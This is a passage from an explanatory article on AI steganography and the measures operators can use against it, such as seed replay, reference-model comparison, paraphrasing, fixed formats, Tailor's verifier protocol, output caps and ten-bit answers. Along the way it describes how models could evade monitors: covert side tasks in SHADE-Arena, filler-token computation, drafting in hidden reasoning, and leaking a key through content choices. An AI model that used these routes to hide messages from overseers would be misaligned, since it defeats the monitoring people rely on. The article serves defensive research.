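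The risk report also describes limited computation that leaves no trace in the text. Opus 4.6 solves some problems slightly better when it first processes meaningless filler such as "1 2 3". Anthropic thinks the model uses the extra processing for parallel calculations, since filler can't pass intermediate results from one step to the next. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could therefore miss a simple decision to signal something.

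In SHADE-Arena, another test in the report, a model has to complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded undetected in 18 percent of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning, and in 16 percent when it worked without reasoning. The side task is an action rather than a hidden message, so the result is only indirect evidence about signalling. Anthropic notes that it didn't train the model for the task, and such training might have raised the success rate.

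Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In the card's table of contents, the section on abilities related to evading safeguards lists SHADE-Arena, a similar test called LinuxArena, and tests of rare actions and of control over reasoning, but no separate steganography test. The February judgement about Opus 4.6 therefore shouldn't be applied to Mythos 5.1.

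### Which signals survive a fixed seed

The experiments differ in what carries the message, and this determines whether an audit of the draw can stop it.

| Sender | What carries the message | Result under a fixed seed and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Server that uses message bits as random numbers | Changed draws | Replay catches it, except within the accepted tokens |
| Operator or user who picks the seed, as in Mächtle and colleagues | The seed | A trusted generator prevents it |
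| Model trained to leak, as in Meier and colleagues | The weights' response to the secret | The response passes |
| Model that hides something on request, as in Karpov | The model's response to the prompt | The response passes, but the log contains the request |

Training the model to leak raised the probability of words that fit the secret. The random draws don't carry the message, but they introduce errors when they occasionally select other words. The majority vote works because these errors differ between responses. It would still work with audited seeds, since each new request gets a new seed, but the attacker needs several requests that contain the same secret.

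Fixing one seed per request leaves the average success rate unchanged but prevents a sender from generating new answers to the same request until one works. Claude Opus 4.5 hid a whole four-digit sequence in 54 percent of Karpov's trials. A sender that could generate three independent answers and pick a correct one would succeed about 90 percent of the time (own calculation).

A model that reasons before it answers can get around this limit. It can write several drafts in its hidden reasoning and send the one that carries the right message, all within a single response and from a single seed. Karpov's trials don't measure how much this would help, because they ran with internal reasoning switched off where possible. But the drafts would be in the log, where an auditor who reads the reasoning could find them.

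## Narrowing the choice of content

Even with a fixed seed, a model can send hidden signals through the content of its answers. An operator can add measures that expose such signals or reduce the number of answers the model can choose from. All of these measures take extra computing time, lower the quality of the answers, or both.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

During replay, the verifier computes the suspect model's probabilities at every position. It can then run a second, trusted model over the same text and compare the two sets of probabilities. Suppose this reference model gives "begin" and "start" a probability of 0.5 each, while the suspect gives "begin" 0.999. The word looks ordinary in the text, but the suspect is nearly certain to choose it where the reference model is evenly split, as would happen if the suspect were using the word to encode a hidden bit.

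The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the difference:

D = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the suspect's probability for token i and q_i is the reference model's. The forced choice above has a divergence of 0.99 bits, and a 60/40 tilt has a divergence of 0.03 bits (own calculation). A receiver without the seed would get the same number of hidden bits from the word, so a signal that is harder to measure carries fewer of them.

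Unfortunately, two honest models also differ. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations with Mistral-7B. Compressing a text with a model other than its source takes extra bits, on average as many as the divergence between the source and that model. Training Mistral-7B further on conversations about the same topic reduced the compressed size from about 2.7 to 1.4 bits per token. The original Mistral-7B therefore diverged from the source by at least 1.3 bits per token, or about 650 bits over 500 tokens (own calculations). Ten forced choices would add only ten bits to that.

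The verifier therefore has to look for positions where the reference model gives several tokens a substantial probability and the suspect model gives nearly all the probability to one. This works only if the two models have similar ability. On the AIME mathematics competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94 percent of the problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 58 percent. If Opus puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer and Haiku spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000, the correct answer can look like a hidden message of about 10 bits (own calculation).

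A trusted model of similar ability is hard to find for a company's strongest model. The best candidate may be a version of that model saved before the training that raised suspicion. For a downloaded model like the ones Meier and colleagues trained to leak, the original open model is a natural choice.

If a model reasons before answering, the comparison also has to cover its hidden reasoning, because the model chooses its content there. Once it has drafted its answer, nearly every word of the final version is certain, and a reference model given the same draft will predict the same words.

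If the operator knows which part of the input is secret, the verifier doesn't need a second model. It replaces the secret with a random key, as in the experiment of changing a logged key, but keeps the response and only recomputes the probabilities. If a model forces one bit per word, the probabilities of about half of the forced words would drop from 0.999 to 0.001, while an honest model's probabilities should barely change. This wouldn't work for a summary of a confidential document, because an honest summary also depends on the document.

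Either comparison needs another pass over the text, which roughly doubles the compute needed for replay. It also removes hidden bits only if the operator blocks the responses it flags.

### Comparing what two readers learn

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that nobody can build a reliable reference for a model's written reasoning, because collecting samples without hidden messages would already require a way to detect them. They propose comparing how much a text helps the suspected receiver with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

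In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, and one that had learned no code words gained about 4 (calculated here from the reported ratio).

In a separate test with partly scrambled text, a weaker trusted model sometimes gained more than the receiver because it started out worse at the task. Such a gain could mask a hidden message.

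The method suits a model that leaves notes for itself or for another model that the auditor can test. It is less useful against a leak to an outsider, whose behaviour the auditor can't observe. It also needs a task with known answers, and it misses information that the receiver saves for later.

### Rewriting the answer

A trusted model can paraphrase each answer before release. If the original uses "begin" or "start" depending on a hidden bit, the paraphrase may use "start" in both cases. But paraphrasing does not remove signals in the choice of facts or recommendations.

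In Tailor's tests with open models, a decoder guessed the sender's hidden state correctly 31.5 percentage points more often than the best blind guess when messages went through unchanged. Paraphrasing cut this advantage by about a quarter (own calculation), to 24.1 points. The share of tasks completed exactly also fell, from 62.5 to 59.7 percent.

Anwar and colleagues got a better result by training a paraphraser to close the gap between the two readers in the coin-flip task, with a penalty if the receiver's answer changed. This paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable to the trusted model, while one trained only to preserve the answer did not. Readable content is ideal for a monitor, but a paraphraser that decodes a hidden password would print it, so the operator also needs a filter that searches the rewritten text for secrets.

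Some codes are designed to survive paraphrasing, so paraphrasing is also a poor test for hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues criticize Anthropic's method of training one copy of a base model on original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning, then comparing their performance. If the code survives the paraphrase, both copies may do equally well, and the test would then miss the code. If the paraphrase drops a legitimate reasoning step, the test can give a false positive.

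The paraphraser also draws tokens at random, so whoever controls its machine could reopen the whole token-choice channel. Its draws need the same seed generator, log and replay as the original model's. The generator should issue the paraphraser's seed only after the gateway has logged the original answer. Otherwise, a compromised server could try several acceptable answers and send the one whose paraphrase carries the intended bits. The paraphraser should see the original answer but not the secrets in the prompt.

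Paraphrasing takes much more compute than replay, because the trusted model has to generate new text instead of reading existing text in one pass. The user also has to wait for the original to finish. Paraphrasing must leave code, quotations and exact figures unchanged, so anything hidden in them remains.

### Allowing only one form

Fixed formats work well for messages between programs, where monotonous wording doesn't matter. Suppose an AI agent calls a tool with five labelled fields in any order and can use any of three names for the tool. The order can carry 6.9 bits and the name 1.6 bits (own calculation). The gateway can remove both channels by sorting the fields and replacing the three names with one. It can standardize optional fields, number formats and spacing in the same way.

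The gateway must merge only names that mean the same thing. One of Tailor's examples treats "notify" as an alias for "report", but in many systems those would be different actions, and replacing one with the other would change what the agent does.

Sorting a list of ten items alphabetically removes the 21.8 bits that its order could carry, but the choice of items can still carry information. If 20 items are equally suitable, there are 184,756 ways to pick ten of them, so the choice can carry 17.5 bits (own calculation).

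A tie-break rule can take such a selection away from the model. The gateway lists the acceptable options in a fixed order and uses a random number from the trusted generator to pick one. The options have to come from a fixed catalogue or a trusted program, because a model that wrote the list could include only the option it wanted. A tie-break also lowers quality if the options aren't equally good.

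### What Tailor's protocol shows

Tailor's single-author preprint from February 2026 combines these ideas. Each message between agents must pass a small verifier before any other agent can act on it. The verifier puts the fields into standard form. It then checks that the message uses the current policy, the scheduled public random value and permitted fields, that it continues the recorded conversation, and that it includes a valid proof linking these parts. Messages that fail any check never enter the conversation.

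With a full proof for every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per turn. When only about one turn in six needed a proof, the other turns took a median of 0.3 milliseconds.

The abstract reports a decoder advantage of zero, but other tests in the preprint found much more leakage.

| Test | Decoder's advantage | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict setting, maximum | 0 points | 0.064 bits |
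| Open models, summarizing | 2.4 points | – |
| Open models, using tools | 13.1 points | – |
| Open models, planning | 34.5 points | – |
| Open models, negotiating | 34.5 points | – |
| Adaptive attacker, worst case | 5.0 points | 2.585 bits |

The zero comes from synthetic tests with deterministic controls. Open models such as Llama 3.1 8B did leak, most of all in planning and negotiation. The adaptive attacker's worst-case leakage equals log₂ 6, the capacity of a free choice among six options (own calculation). Tailor doesn't explain how this fits with an advantage of only 5 points.

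Tailor's results also give little reason to use the proofs. In the comparison of simpler defences, a fixed format without proofs reduced the decoder's average advantage to zero. Proofs may still help when the agents' operators don't trust each other, but these tests don't measure that benefit.

Tailor proves that leakage is at most the information in the permitted choices plus an allowance for channels the verifier doesn't fully control, such as timing. The operator has to estimate this allowance, and the limit holds only if the estimate is large enough.

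### Capping the total output

If a building's network connection can send out only 10 gigabytes, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes through it, however they encode the data. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, notes that such limits are relatively simple to enforce. The limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, so compressing that traffic allows a lower limit.

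Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compress text with arithmetic coding. A small model on each side of the connection predicts the next token, and a token with predicted probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to send. With small add-ons trained for different topics, their compressor needed 1.37 bits per token on chat text, so a 500-token answer takes about 685 bits. A service that sends 500 million such answers a day could set its daily cap near 43 gigabytes, plus room for busy periods, and without that extra room, stealing a terabyte would take at least 23 days (own calculations).

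The companion post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates ten days because it counts two bytes per token instead of four. It presents its traffic figures as rough.

A sender who imitates normal chat text already needs 20 to 40 days to send a terabyte, so the cap hardly slows them. The cap stops faster senders who don't care about looking normal, without having to detect them. An attacker who filled the whole cap would also crowd out paying customers, so a stealthy one could use only the spare capacity or ordinary-looking answers.

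Compression brings back the problem of numerical noise, because a tiny mismatch between the two sides can garble the rest of the message. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they don't consider this robust yet.

Asking the model to shorten its answer further reduces the number of bits needed to send it. On competition mathematics, short rewrites were about a quarter of the original length and took roughly half as many bits. When the researchers generated several rewrites and kept the most compressible one, accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of picking a rewrite at random. The rewrites may leave out explanations a reader wanted, and the tests didn't check for this.

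### Ten yes/no answers

The most extreme method in the same paper sends only ten bits per problem. A small model outside the protected area attempts the problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its solution. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its solution. The small model doesn't have to send its questions, because the large model's side can run an identical copy of it to generate them.

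This limits the large model and its server to ten bits per response, including any information carried by the choice of content, but it reduces quality. The table shows how often the method corrected Haiku's wrong answers to problems that a stronger model had got right. In the middle column, Haiku answered its own questions without help from the large model.

| Benchmark | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
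|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Competition geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. The abstract's highest figure, 72 percent, comes from a set of only 12 problems. The researchers also gave Opus the correct answers, which wouldn't be possible in a live service. According to the companion post, the method isn't ready for production.

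### One response through every measure

Suppose a customer asks for ten suppliers and a delivery plan, and the model's input contains a 128-bit key. The answer has 500 tokens. Twenty suppliers and four plans would be equally good, and the model can also order the list freely and make 20 two-way choices of wording. These choices can carry 61 bits. That estimate applies only to this particular code, and a more sophisticated one could use more of the 685 bits in ordinary text.

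The table separates the model's signals from those of a compromised server that steers the draws. It assumes that trusted machines do the paraphrasing and sorting, so those steps can't add hidden bits (own calculations).

| Measure added | Server's token choices | Model's content choices | Responses for the model to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 bits | 61 bits | 3 |
| Fixed seed and replay | 43 bits | 61 bits | 3 |
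| Reference model | 43 bits | 61 bits, unless flagged | 3 |
| Paraphrase | At most 43 bits | 41 bits | 4 |
| Sorted list, random choice of plan | At most 43 bits | 17.5 bits | 8 |
| Compression and output cap | At most 43 bits | 17.5 bits | 8 |
| Ten yes/no answers instead | 10 bits, shared with the model | 10 bits, shared with the server | 13 |

The paraphrase row assumes that paraphrasing removes all 20 wording choices, which is optimistic given Tailor's measurements. The output cap changes nothing here because it allows 685 bits per answer, a limit that protects a terabyte of weights but is too loose to protect a key.

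The remaining 17.5 bits are in the choice of suppliers. A trusted program could reduce this to zero by picking ten of the 20 at random, but only if all 20 were known to be equally good. If the customer is paying for the model's judgement of the suppliers, the operator has to leave the choice to the model and keep the key out of its input.
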